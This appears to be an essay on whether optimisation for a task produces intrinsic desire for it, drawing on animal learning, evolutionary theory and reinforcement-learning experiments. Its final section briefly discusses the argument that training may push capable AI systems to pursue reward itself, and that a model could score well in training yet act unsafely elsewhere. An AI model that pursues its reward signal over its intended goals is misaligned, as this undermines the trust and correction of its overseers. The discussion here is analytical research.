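# When Optimisation for a Task Produces Intrinsic Desire for the Task

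## What it means to want an activity for its own sake

A house cat with food in its bowl catches a mouse in the garden, kills it and walks away from the body. Cats hunt because hunting fed their ancestors, but this cat didn't need a meal and didn't eat the one it caught. It may have wanted to hunt, or it may have wanted to eat and been put off at the last moment. Or it may not have wanted anything, and the sight of something small and quick set off a routine. Similar questions arise about mice selectively bred for running, people who keep practising a skill that no longer pays, and AI systems trained to score well on a task. In each case some process has optimised a creature or a machine for an activity, and it is unclear whether the result wants the activity itself or only what the activity brings.

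An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something only as a means to something else. A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. A cat could likewise want the chase both for its own sake and for the meat, so proving that it wants the meat does not prove that it is indifferent to the chase itself.

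Writers on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, use "terminal value" or "terminal goal" for what philosophers call an intrinsic desire. In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek describe a student who studies only to qualify for a job. The job is the terminal value, and good grades are a means to it. They also warn that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI, and that nobody knows how well it fits living things.

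A desire can also persist when it isn't affecting what someone thinks or does. Someone who wants new skates for two months doesn't think about them the whole time, but the standing desire can still make them look at skates in a shop window. Here, "drive" means a standing intrinsic desire that starts and sustains a kind of activity. The psychologist Clark Hull used the word more narrowly, for the motivation produced by a bodily need such as hunger. He thought animals work for other things only because those things have become associated with relieving such needs.

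### Two answers to why the cat hunts

"Cats hunt in order to eat" is true of how cats evolved, but it leaves open what motivates a particular cat to hunt. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, illustrated this distinction with a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He gave four legitimate causes for its departure. Two were proximate causes, which belong to the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. A cold air mass had come through that day, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. The other two were ultimate causes, the evolutionary reasons the mechanism exists. An insect-eater that stayed for the winter would starve, and the warbler had inherited a constitution that responds to such cues, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacked. Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division,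 with separate questions for how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, how it aids survival and how it evolved.

Mayr also argued that an individual that carries a programme, including a programmed computer, can act purposefully, but that natural selection has no purposes. A cat's desires therefore belong to the proximate explanation of its hunting. Selection favoured cats that got food by hunting, which could have produced either an animal that wants food and hunts to get it or one that wants to hunt for its own sake.

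Reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error from a score, makes the distinction easier to see because its parts are explicit. The reward function is the rule that scores states or actions during learning. The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. The policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions. Lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020) use a small grid in which each step subtracts 0.04 from the score and the larger rewards, plus or minus 1, come at the end.

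A smaller version of that grid is a corridor of three squares with food after the last one. On each square, the agent can either walk on or stop for good. Food scores 1, each step scores −0.04, and stopping scores 0. An agent that has learned the corridor values the last square at 0.96 (the food less one step), the middle square at 0.92 and the first at 0.88. Its policy is to walk on from every square. A second agent's reward function gives +0.04 for each step and the same 1 for food. Its values are slightly higher, but its policy is identical. Nobody watching the two agents could tell them apart, even though each step lowers the first agent's score and raises the second's.

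If the food is removed, the agent that is rewarded for walking never stops, while the agent that is penalised for walking keeps going only for a while, because its estimates are still high. If each visit moves an estimate halfway towards what actually followed, the estimate for the last square falls from 0.96 to 0.46 after one walk without food. After five such walks it is below zero, and the agent stops there. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, match learned values of this sort to what psychologists call a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus that became rewarding by predicting a reward. Behaviour driven by a secondary reinforcer can look like intrinsic desire until the learned value wears off.

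In the corridor example, the reward function determines what each agent wants, because both agents are still learning from it. A network that has finished training is no longer learning from its reward function, so the claim that this function determines what the network wants needs a separate argument.

### Five signs of an intrinsic desire

With cats nobody can read off the reward function, and with large networks nobody can yet do so reliably either. Most of the evidence is behaviour. Five patterns count in favour of an intrinsic desire:

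1. Persistence without payoff. The subject carries on when the payoff is gone, or when it already has as much as it can use. Singh and colleagues cite the rhesus monkeys of the psychologist Harry Harlow, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that earned them nothing.
2. Working for access. The subject does something else, preferably something costly or newly learned, to get a chance at the activity. Monkeys will press a bar for a look out of a window, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new place.
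3. Preference over the payoff. When both are available, the subject takes the activity. Under certain conditions hungry rats would rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat.
4. Rebound after deprivation. After a spell without the activity, the subject does more of it than usual.
5. Seeking new occasions. The subject looks for opportunities, or sets them up, where nobody has put one in front of it, including kinds it has never met before.

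Hull's followers explained findings like the monkeys at the window by arguing that the view must once have been paired with food or safety and become a secondary reinforcer, attractive by association. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before there has been time for the many pairings it would require. Secondary reinforcers also lose their effect unless they are paired with the primary reward again fairly often, whereas the chance to explore keeps its effect without further pairing. To judge whether a subject wants an activity for its own sake, it therefore matters how long the subject persists without other rewards and what it experienced beforehand.

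Some of these signs are also stronger evidence than others. Choosing the activity over its payoff is strong evidence in a hungry animal but weak evidence in a full one, which has little use for food. Rebound is the weakest sign. Many intrinsic desires do not build up with waiting (someone who loves crosswords and misses a week need not do twice as many the next), and an animal just out of a cramped cage may run more because it is stiff. A rebound is useful evidence mainly when other activities do not increase along with it. Working for access and seeking new occasions are stronger evidence, because both require behaviour that was not part of the original activity.

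### Outcome devaluation and its limits

Outcome devaluation is the standard laboratory test of whether an animal acts for a payoff. Experimenters make the payoff worthless, then check whether the animal still performs the action that earned it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a classic version. Rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. Away from the task, the experimenters paired one food with a toxin until the rats developed an aversion to it. They then let the rats perform both actions again but gave them no food, so the rats could learn nothing new from the results. The rats cut back on the action that had earned the food they now disliked. They had evidently kept track of which action led to which food, and they acted on each food's current value. This is strong evidence that their desire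 to perform the action was instrumental.

When an animal fails to cut back, researchers usually call the behaviour a habit, meaning a response that a familiar cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Eder and Dignath give the example of Tom, who opens a beer after work whether or not he is thirsty, but would not have drunk it at another time or place.

"No change" can have many causes. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that a confused rat gives the same result as a habitual one, and they set out to find a positive mark of habit. They trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals made of sound and light. During each signal only one lever delivered food, and both levers delivered the same sugar pellets. Then, on three days, half the rats ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill; the other half received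 harmless salt water. In a test without pellets, the two groups pressed about equally. When pellets came back, the rats with the aversion pressed less and ate fewer of the pellets they earned, so the devaluation had worked. The rats had also kept pressing the lever that matched each signal, which supported habit over confusion. In a second experiment, pressing during one of the signals earned pellets on only half its appearances. Pressing during that signal became sensitive to devaluation again, while pressing during the reliable signal did not.

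Devaluation alone could not have shown this. Poisoning the pellets changes their value but not the value of pressing, so a rat that enjoyed pressing would have kept pressing, just as a rat with a habit does. The match between signal and lever is the deciding evidence, because a rat that enjoyed pressing for its own sake would have no obvious reason to favour the lever that went with the signal.

De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, raises the related worry that the devaluation may be too weak or may target the wrong goal. In one well-known study, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped. Habit is the obvious explanation. De Houwer's alternative is that the regulars find a film incomplete without popcorn, so eating it has merit for them even when it tastes bad. Such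 a motive is very nearly a desire for the activity. He adds that if further studies fail to support this alternative, researchers should accept that the behaviour is habitual.

Newer evidence supports the worry about weak devaluation, at least for people. In earlier experiments volunteers ate one food until they were full, and most then kept pressing the key that earned it, even after a single day's training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the food with money and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Most of their 107 participants adjusted their pressing, and training for three days rather than one made no difference. Those who kept pressing tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, some because they had misunderstood the instructions. A lot of what looked like habit was people still pursuing the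 payoff. Psychologists still disagree about how far this goes. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends habits that run independently of goals, while *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* takes the contrary view.

The method gives clearer evidence that an animal acted for a payoff than that it wanted the activity for its own sake. If the animal stops when the payoff becomes worthless, it was acting largely for the payoff. If it continues, it may be acting from habit, desire the activity intrinsically, expect some other payoff, or still value the original one because the experimenter failed to spoil it.

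### What training can leave behind

Selection, breeding and training all reward performance, but at least four different things inside an animal or machine can produce the same performance. It may have the skill without any desire to use it, like a typist who types well but never for fun. It may act from habit. It may desire the activity itself. Or it may desire a reward, such as food or a high score, and perform the activity because that has been the way to get it.

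A tendency to act, however strong, is not by itself a desire. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who tends to stutter, which does not mean she wants to. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people hesitate to say that Radioman wants the radios on.

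The five signs sort the four cases roughly as follows.

| Sign | Skill only | Habit | Desire for the activity | Desire for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence without payoff | No | Yes, when the old cue is present | Yes | Until it learns that the reward has gone |
| Working for access | No | No | Yes | Only if access leads to the reward |
| Preference over the payoff | No | Perhaps, in the familiar setting | Yes, if the desire is strong | No |
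| Rebound after deprivation | No | No | Often | For the reward, by whatever route |
| Seeking new occasions | No | No | Yes | Only where it expects the reward |

Real cases will often be mixtures. Desire for the activity and desire for the reward are the hardest pair to separate, because as long as the two come together, a subject that wants either will seek out both. Researchers can distinguish them by offering either one without the other and waiting long enough for the subject to learn which it is getting.

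### Desire without feeling

None of the five signs depends on how anything feels, and some readers will think this leaves out the most important part of desire. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, counts three main answers to what a desire essentially is: something that leads to action, something connected to pleasure, or something that lets its owner learn from reward.

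Timothy Schroeder himself defends the last of these in later work with Nomy Arpaly. On their reward theory, to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. As Pober explains, the brain's reward system continually computes expected and actual reward, and the difference between them is a signal that strengthens or weakens the behaviour that came before. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, a novice dancer who steps back in rhythm with his partner and sees the partner smile. If the smile sets off a positive learning signal, Juan becomes more likely to repeat the step, and the partner's approval is plausibly something he desires. Action and pleasure usually follow from a desire, but on this account neither is part of what a desire is, so a system with no feelings could have desires.

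The main objection is that the theory counts too many things as desires. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a creature whose learning is driven by representations of sunshine. Under the theory, it could count as desiring sunny days even if it felt nothing about the weather and had no inclination to do anything about it. To most people that does not sound like desire. Defenders can answer that science sometimes discovers that a familiar thing lacks the features people most associate with it, but this will not persuade anyone who takes the everyday concept as the guide.

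"Desire" here means a functional state in a looser sense than Schroeder's: whatever internal organisation produces enough of the five signs. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes a similar account, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, whatever feelings come with it. Using the word this way leaves open whether a cat or a machine is conscious. It also avoids an awkward result for AI. On a strict reading of the reward theory, a network that has finished training and no longer learns from reward has no desires, even if it goes to great lengths to continue its task.

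## Evolutionary theory: why selection builds desires for means

Natural selection has one criterion, the number of copies of a gene that reach later generations. Animals want food, sex, warmth and, when young, play, which are at best means to that end, and they don't seem to want the end itself.

Selection builds desires for means because organisms are, in the words of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* treats this as a central principle of evolutionary biology. Selection acts on inherited mechanisms, through the average number of offspring their carriers had, and not on an animal's decisions as it makes them. The mechanisms therefore run whether or not they still help. The wiki gives taste as an example. If human taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many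 calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, because human taste evolved to suit an ancestral diet.

A desire for descendants would also be nearly useless as a guide. An animal rarely lives to see its great-grandchildren, so it could never observe whether eating a particular berry had led to more of them. It would have to work that out from a detailed knowledge of biology. An animal that likes sweet things can instead judge the berry by its taste in about a second.

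This explains why animals desire means to reproduction rather than only reproduction itself, but not which means they desire. Food is a means to offspring, hunting is a means to food, and stalking is a means to a successful hunt. A cat that hunts only for food is executing its adaptations just as much as one that wants to hunt for its own sake. To predict the desire to hunt, a theory has to explain when selection produces intrinsic desires for means further down this chain.

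### Direct and indirect motives

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson discuss a version of this problem in *Unto Others*. They ask whether human parents want their children to do well for its own sake (a direct motive) or only as a means to the parents' own pleasure and freedom from pain (an indirect one). If the motive is indirect, parents help because they feel good when the child thrives and bad when it suffers. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, reconstructs the argument in more detail and then criticises it.

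Sober and Wilson compared direct and indirect desires by availability, reliability and energy use. Selection can spread only a trait that some ancestors already had. It favours parents whose care seldom fails, and it works against mechanisms that take a lot of energy to build and run. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that a direct desire was less available or needed more energy than an indirect one, so their argument depends on reliability.

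Several of Sober and Wilson's reasons for expecting direct desires are weak. An indirect motive works only if believing that a child is in trouble makes the parent feel bad, and that link might fail or produce too little feeling. For example, a parent has to get more pleasure from a child's welfare than from chocolate ice cream. But Stich points out that fear depends on the same sort of link. A tiger on the path has to frighten a person much more than the prospect of a stubbed toe, and evolution produced that difference. Direct desires need calibrating too, since they compete with each other. Sober and Wilson also argued that parents with both motives would be more reliable than parents with one. But backups use resources, and evolution doesn't always produce them, even for an organ as vital as the heart.

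Their best argument applies to much more than parenthood. An instrumental desire depends on a belief that the means leads to the end, and experience can overturn that belief. A parent who helps a child in order to feel better will be less inclined to help after repeatedly feeling no better, while a parent who simply wants the child to do well doesn't depend on that belief. Similarly, an animal that hunts only because it expects food will hunt less after a run of failures, perhaps just when it most needs to keep trying.

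Stich takes this argument seriously but thinks it has a gap. Some belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, hardly respond to evidence. On Noam Chomsky's account of language, for instance, people follow grammatical rules they can't state, and someone with a thoroughly mistaken theory of those rules goes on speaking as before. If "helping my child will make me feel better" were a state of this kind, the desire to help would still be instrumental, but it would be as stable as an intrinsic desire. There would then be no reason for selection to favour the direct motive. Stich concludes only that the argument leaves open whether parents are selfish.

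He seems to be right, and his alternative complicates the five signs of intrinsic desire. An animal that unshakeably expects hunting to bring food would keep hunting after the food had gone, so it would show persistence without payoff. Outcome devaluation should still distinguish it from an animal that desires hunting intrinsically, since it would expect hunting to bring only food it no longer wanted.

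### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues found a way to calculate, for simple artificial agents, how useful an intrinsic desire for a means is and in what circumstances, which Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open. They set up two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent learns how to behave over its lifetime, guided by its reward function. The outer search, which stands in for evolution, compares many reward functions by how well the agents that learned from them did.

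The framework needs four ingredients:

- a learning agent *A*, with its learning method and its limits;
- a set *R* of reward functions that the agent could have;
- a distribution *P* of environments in which it might find itself;
- a fitness function *F*, which assigns a number to a complete life history *h*.

An agent with reward function *r* in environment *E* produces a life history, partly by chance. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises expected fitness:

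$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

Read from right to left, the formula scores a life, averages the scores over the lives that this agent might lead in one environment, averages again over the environments, and selects the reward function with the highest result.

One candidate reward function is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of children, the reward could be 1 at each birth and 0 the rest of the time. Because the set *R* includes this fitness-based reward, the optimal reward function can never do worse than it on average. When another reward function does better, selection favours agents that find something other than success rewarding.

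The two searches also capture different kinds of knowledge. Only knowledge that holds across environments is useful in the reward function, while the agent learns the particulars of its own environment during its life. A breeder who selects mice for wheel running carries out an outer search with a different *F*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, so only the inner search remains. Whether training a neural network resembles evolution in other ways is a separate question.

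### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested this in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the four corners held boxes, giving six possible layouts. The agent could move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always held food (except in a variant described below). When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Eating satiated the agent for one step and added 1 to its fitness.

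The agent started out knowing nothing useful. It kept an estimate *Q* of the future reward from each action *a* in each state *s*, and after every step it moved that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it had just found:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + 0.99 \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward it received, *s′* is the state it reached, and *b* ranges over the actions available there. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acted at random.

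The outer search covered 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box positions, and none could depend on the agent's location. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best "food-only" function, which distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry.

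| State of the agent | Constant: best | Constant: best food-only | Step: best | Step: best food-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
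| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself, and it produced more meals over a lifetime than the best food-only function. In the step condition, the reward for the half-open state is slightly below zero but still higher than the −0.05 for any other hungry state, and this difference draws the agent to the boxes.

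The advantage is easiest to explain in the step condition, where a food-only agent receives the same −0.01 for 10,000 steps whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn about boxes. During that time, the agent that finds opening boxes rewarding learns where they are, how to open them and how to get round the barriers. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the agent with the best reward function ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food arrived. The food-only agent sped up gradually because it was only then learning that boxes led to food.

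Rewarding the means helps even in the constant condition, where food is available from the first step. A beginner that picks among its six actions at random will open a closed box one time in six, but will open it and then eat only one time in 36. It therefore gets the reward for opening about six times as often as the reward for eating. The reward for opening also comes one step earlier, so it takes fewer repetitions to influence the steps that lead up to opening the box.

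The best reward function also led the agent to a better routine. It gave more reward for eating when both boxes were open, which encouraged the agent to run back and forth and eat from each. Agents rewarded only for food mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. Running was usually better because an open box took ten steps to close on average, and the walk between boxes took fewer. The experimenters chose the closing probability to make this true.

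Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more often than the best one did, and their agents ate less because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that opening a box pays *b*, eating pays *f*, and the next closed box is *d* steps away. An agent that skips the meal earns *b* every *d* + 1 steps, and an agent that eats earns *b* + *f* every *d* + 2 steps. Eating is worthwhile only if

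$$\frac{b+f}{d+2} > \frac{b}{d+1}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad b < (d+1)f.$$

When boxes are seven steps apart, an agent skips meals once its reward for opening a box is more than eight times its reward for eating. It then prefers opening them to eating, and selection starts to act against the drive to open boxes.

That limit is generous, but it applies to an agent with nothing left to learn. The range of rewards that worked was much narrower in a second experiment in the 2009 paper, where Singh and colleagues put food in one corner and water in another. Only food counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best food-only function penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step, and only penalties fairly close to it helped. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent drank so much that it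 didn't eat often enough.

By the first of the five signs, the agent in the step condition clearly wants to open boxes, because it does so for half its life without getting any food. The experimenters could read this from its reward function, so the more important finding is that a search that counted only meals selected that function from 54,000 candidates. But the search could help the agent only by changing its rewards. It couldn't give the agent an inborn skill at opening boxes or one of Stich's unshakeable expectations. The experiment therefore shows that selection on rewards favours a drive, but leaves open whether selection would act on rewards if it had other options.

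### When a drive is worth having

Singh and colleagues found a much larger effect in an agent with a fault in its reasoning. The agent had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and could see the worm only when they were on the same square. After it ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept predicting food where it had eaten before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function also rewarded actions the agent hadn't taken recently, with a weight of 0.989 against 0.147 for eating, and the agent with that reward function ate about 409.

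This curiosity compensated for the fault without ever improving the agent's reasoning, and it had to last for the agent's whole life because the fault did.

A simple inequality brings together the conditions that favour a drive. Suppose that an activity leads to the payoff in a fraction *p* of environments. In those environments, a drive to do it adds *G* to the agent's fitness by saving it the trouble of discovering the connection. In the rest, the drive wastes effort that costs *C*. Selection favours the drive when

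$$pG > (1-p)\,C.$$

The gain *G* is large when the learner has a short life, poor senses or a wrong model of the world. It is also large when the reward comes late, since an agent can't learn from a reward that hasn't arrived. The probability *p* is large when the means works in nearly all environments, as opening boxes did in all six layouts. If a drive gains 60 meals where it works and wastes 20 where it doesn't, it must work in more than a quarter of environments to produce a net gain on average.

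An inborn expectation would be a simpler alternative to a drive. Evolution could give the agent a high initial estimate of the value of opening boxes and let learning correct it. Singh and colleagues explain that this would fail in the step condition because the estimate would have to last through 10,000 steps without food, and ordinary learning would erase it first. This gives some support to Sober and Wilson's best argument, since an ordinary belief about a means can fade before it becomes useful. Stich's objection still stands, because his unshakeable expectation would amount to an estimate that learning can't change.

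Any change that shrinks *G* enough makes the drive unnecessary. Given a long enough life in an unchanging world, an agent whose learning method eventually finds the best behaviour would need only a reward for food. An agent that learns faster would still have an advantage, because fitness depends on its whole life. An agent that fully understood how the world works would not need the drive at all. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that such an agent would do strictly better by wanting descendants than by also putting weight on "intermediate actions like eating and having sex".

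Frequent and accurate feedback about fitness could also reduce the need for such desires. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded simulated creatures directly for the survival and reproduction of the genes they carried. In two simple environments, these creatures survived and reproduced their genes better than creatures from a leading evolutionary algorithm. A simulation's designer can provide this reward because they can see every copy of every gene, which no animal can do. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the reward still isn't guaranteed to be the best one to learn from. In the boxes experiment, the food-only reward was identical to the fitness measure, yet another reward produced higher fitness.

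In nature, a drive can also stay strong after the activity it motivates no longer improves fitness. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when creatures evolve together, each one's behaviour changes what counts as fit for the others, so evolution keeps adjusting their rewards to changing conditions.

### Rewards learned by gradient

Trying 54,000 reward functions one at a time is feasible only in very small worlds. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead used gradients. They calculated how a small change to each number in the reward function would alter the result, then adjusted all the numbers together. Their reward function was a neural network that took in the agent's whole history. In each lifetime, a new agent started with random behaviour and learned from this reward alone, while the outer search adjusted the network to increase the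 agent's lifetime earnings on the real task. Only the reward function passed from one lifetime to the next.

In one of their tasks, an agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key earned no reward, the value of each box varied from lifetime to lifetime, and every object moved to a new place before each attempt. Agents that learned from the task's own rewards never learned to open a box. Agents that learned from the evolved reward did nearly as well as the best strategy the experimenters could design by hand, because the evolved reward encoded that the key was always necessary. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only the evolved reward carried anything over from earlier lifetimes, but evolution gives animals the same advantage.

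These learned rewards were also more discriminating than the ones in the boxes experiment. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, the reward function encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then stopped. In another task, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts, and the reward function began to discourage the agent from choosing its current favourite a few attempts before the swap. A search over richer reward functions can thus produce a drive that fades when it stops being useful, so when a drive outlasts its usefulness, this may be partly because the available reward functions are too crude.

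Zheng and colleagues also compared inheriting a reward with inheriting a skill, which the boxes experiment had not done. They tested two methods that pass on a ready-made policy. Both performed well from the start, whereas agents that inherited only a reward had to learn everything else first. By the end of their lives, those agents did better than one of the two methods and about as well as the other. When the researchers reversed the controls, so that left meant right and up meant down, the inherited policies did badly but the inherited reward still worked. It also worked for agents that used a different learning method.

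A drive is most useful when the goal stays the same from one generation to the next but the way to reach it varies, as it would for a predator whose prey and terrain differ from place to place. If the way to reach the goal also stays the same, an inborn routine is quicker and needs no desire.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest that selection among reward functions could also occur within an animal's lifetime. They draw on theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete. If some of these patterns are reward functions, the animal might acquire new intrinsic desires through this selection. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment that tests it.

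They call survival the terminal goal and drives such as temperature regulation instrumental. That distinction concerns what Mayr called ultimate causes, the evolutionary reasons a drive exists, so an animal's desire for warmth can still be intrinsic.

Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that drives work like scores to maximise. They think many drives are more like minimum requirements, which an animal meets and then ignores, because body temperature and salt levels have lethal limits. An animal whose drive to hunt worked like thirst would stop after enough hunting and return to it after a spell without any, which is the rebound pattern, whereas one whose drive worked like the reward for opening boxes would go on until something else was more rewarding.

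## Learning theory: whether training a neural network does the same

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the output scores better. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would improve or worsen the score, then adjusts the weight in the direction that improves it. Like natural selection, training responds only to performance, so it too might produce a system that wants to do the activity it performed well.

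This could happen in three ways. The updates might strengthen an attraction to the steps that come before a reward. The activity and the reward might coincide so consistently that the training data are equally consistent with wanting either one. Or the reward function might score the activity directly, either because engineers wanted to speed up learning or because a program inferred the reward from human choices.

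### Credit for the steps before a reward

A reward often arrives after many actions, and the learner has to work out which of them helped. Researchers call this credit assignment. One simple method, the policy gradient, strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π is the probability that the network takes action *a* in state *s*. *G* is the total reward from that step on, α sets the size of the update, and the gradient term is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of that action.

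In the corridor of three squares described earlier, each step gives a reward of −0.04 and the food at the end gives a reward of 1. Suppose the agent has one weight per square, the log-odds of walking on, and starts with an even chance of walking on or stopping. It happens to walk all the way to the food. The total reward from each square onwards is 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. With α set to 1, the update raises the probability of walking on from 0.50 to about 0.61 on the first two squares and 0.62 on the last, and the chance of completing the walk rises from 1 in 8 to nearly 1 in 4. The update makes every step more likely, even though each step has a negative reward. If each step had instead given a reward of 0.04, the probabilities would have risen only slightly more, to between 0.63 and 0.64 on every square.

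Many systems also learn a value function. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the square it has left towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the next square:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Positive value spreads backwards from the food by one square per walk. If every estimate starts at zero and α is a half, only the last square has a positive value (0.48) after the first full walk. The middle square reaches 0.21 after the second walk, and the first square reaches about 0.07 after the third.

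While learning continues, this is a good model of an instrumental desire, since the value fades when the food stops. But developers commonly stop updating a network's weights before they release it. With frozen weights, the corridor agent will keep valuing the last square at 0.96 and walking to it, however often it finds nothing there. This resembles the first sign of intrinsic desire, persistence without reward, but something following a printed list of instructions would do the same. Persistence is better evidence in a network that can take in new information without changing its weights, as a language model can when it reads that a task no longer matters. If the model understands the message and carries on anyway, ignorance of the change can't explain its persistence.

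In a large network, what an update reinforces depends largely on what produced the action. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, sets out a framework in which rewarding a behaviour well makes the model more skilled at it and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. On this account, if the corridor agent walked because it predicted food, the update would strengthen the pull of food. If the next square attracted it, the update would strengthen that attraction. If a fixed response moved it, the update would strengthen a habit. Attraction to the next square has an advantage early in training, because it doesn't require predicting what is at the far end of the corridor, which the network can't yet do well. Credit assignment can therefore entrench a desire for the steps, but the update rule doesn't by itself make that outcome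 more likely than a habit or a desire for the reward.

### When activity and reward coincide

Suppose that the food is always at the end of the corridor during training. An agent that wants food, an agent that wants to reach the end and an agent that wants to walk will all behave alike and receive the same reward, so the reward cannot favour any of them. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives the example of a network that learned to head for the corner of a maze where its cheese had always been. Which of these goals a network learns must therefore depend on something other than the reward. Researchers call this inductive bias, meaning that a given network learns and acts on some concepts more easily than others. Kokotajlo thinks that predicting which ones is at best an art.

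The network's starting point probably matters a great deal. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a strategy that earns reward early gets used more and so earns more, while an equally good alternative may never be tried. The solution a model learns can therefore depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that choosing among strategies from the pretraining data sometimes contributed more than improving them did. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text.) Kokotajlo raises the possibility that goals arise the same way. Pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and later training may fix one of them in place, along with its goals.

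Varied training can make one goal earn more reward than the other. If the food sometimes lies halfway along the corridor, an agent that only wants to walk will pass it and lose reward. How strongly this favours wanting the food depends on how often the goals conflict. If they conflict in one episode in 10,000, a run of a million episodes contains only 100 that could favour one over the other.

Some people expect training to favour a desire for reward itself. In Kokotajlo's version of the argument, a system that wants anything else will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then push it towards caring about the score. For a sufficiently capable system that understands its situation, the best way to get reinforced is to try to. He lists several objections. The conflicts may be too rare to matter over a finite run, or some other goal may match the reward perfectly in training.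 Brains learn from reward too, and most people don't organise their lives around getting it. Reward also doesn't constrain behaviour in situations that training never included. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda starts from a similar concern, noted in *Learning Theory*, that a model could do well on its training measure yet act unsafely elsewhere.

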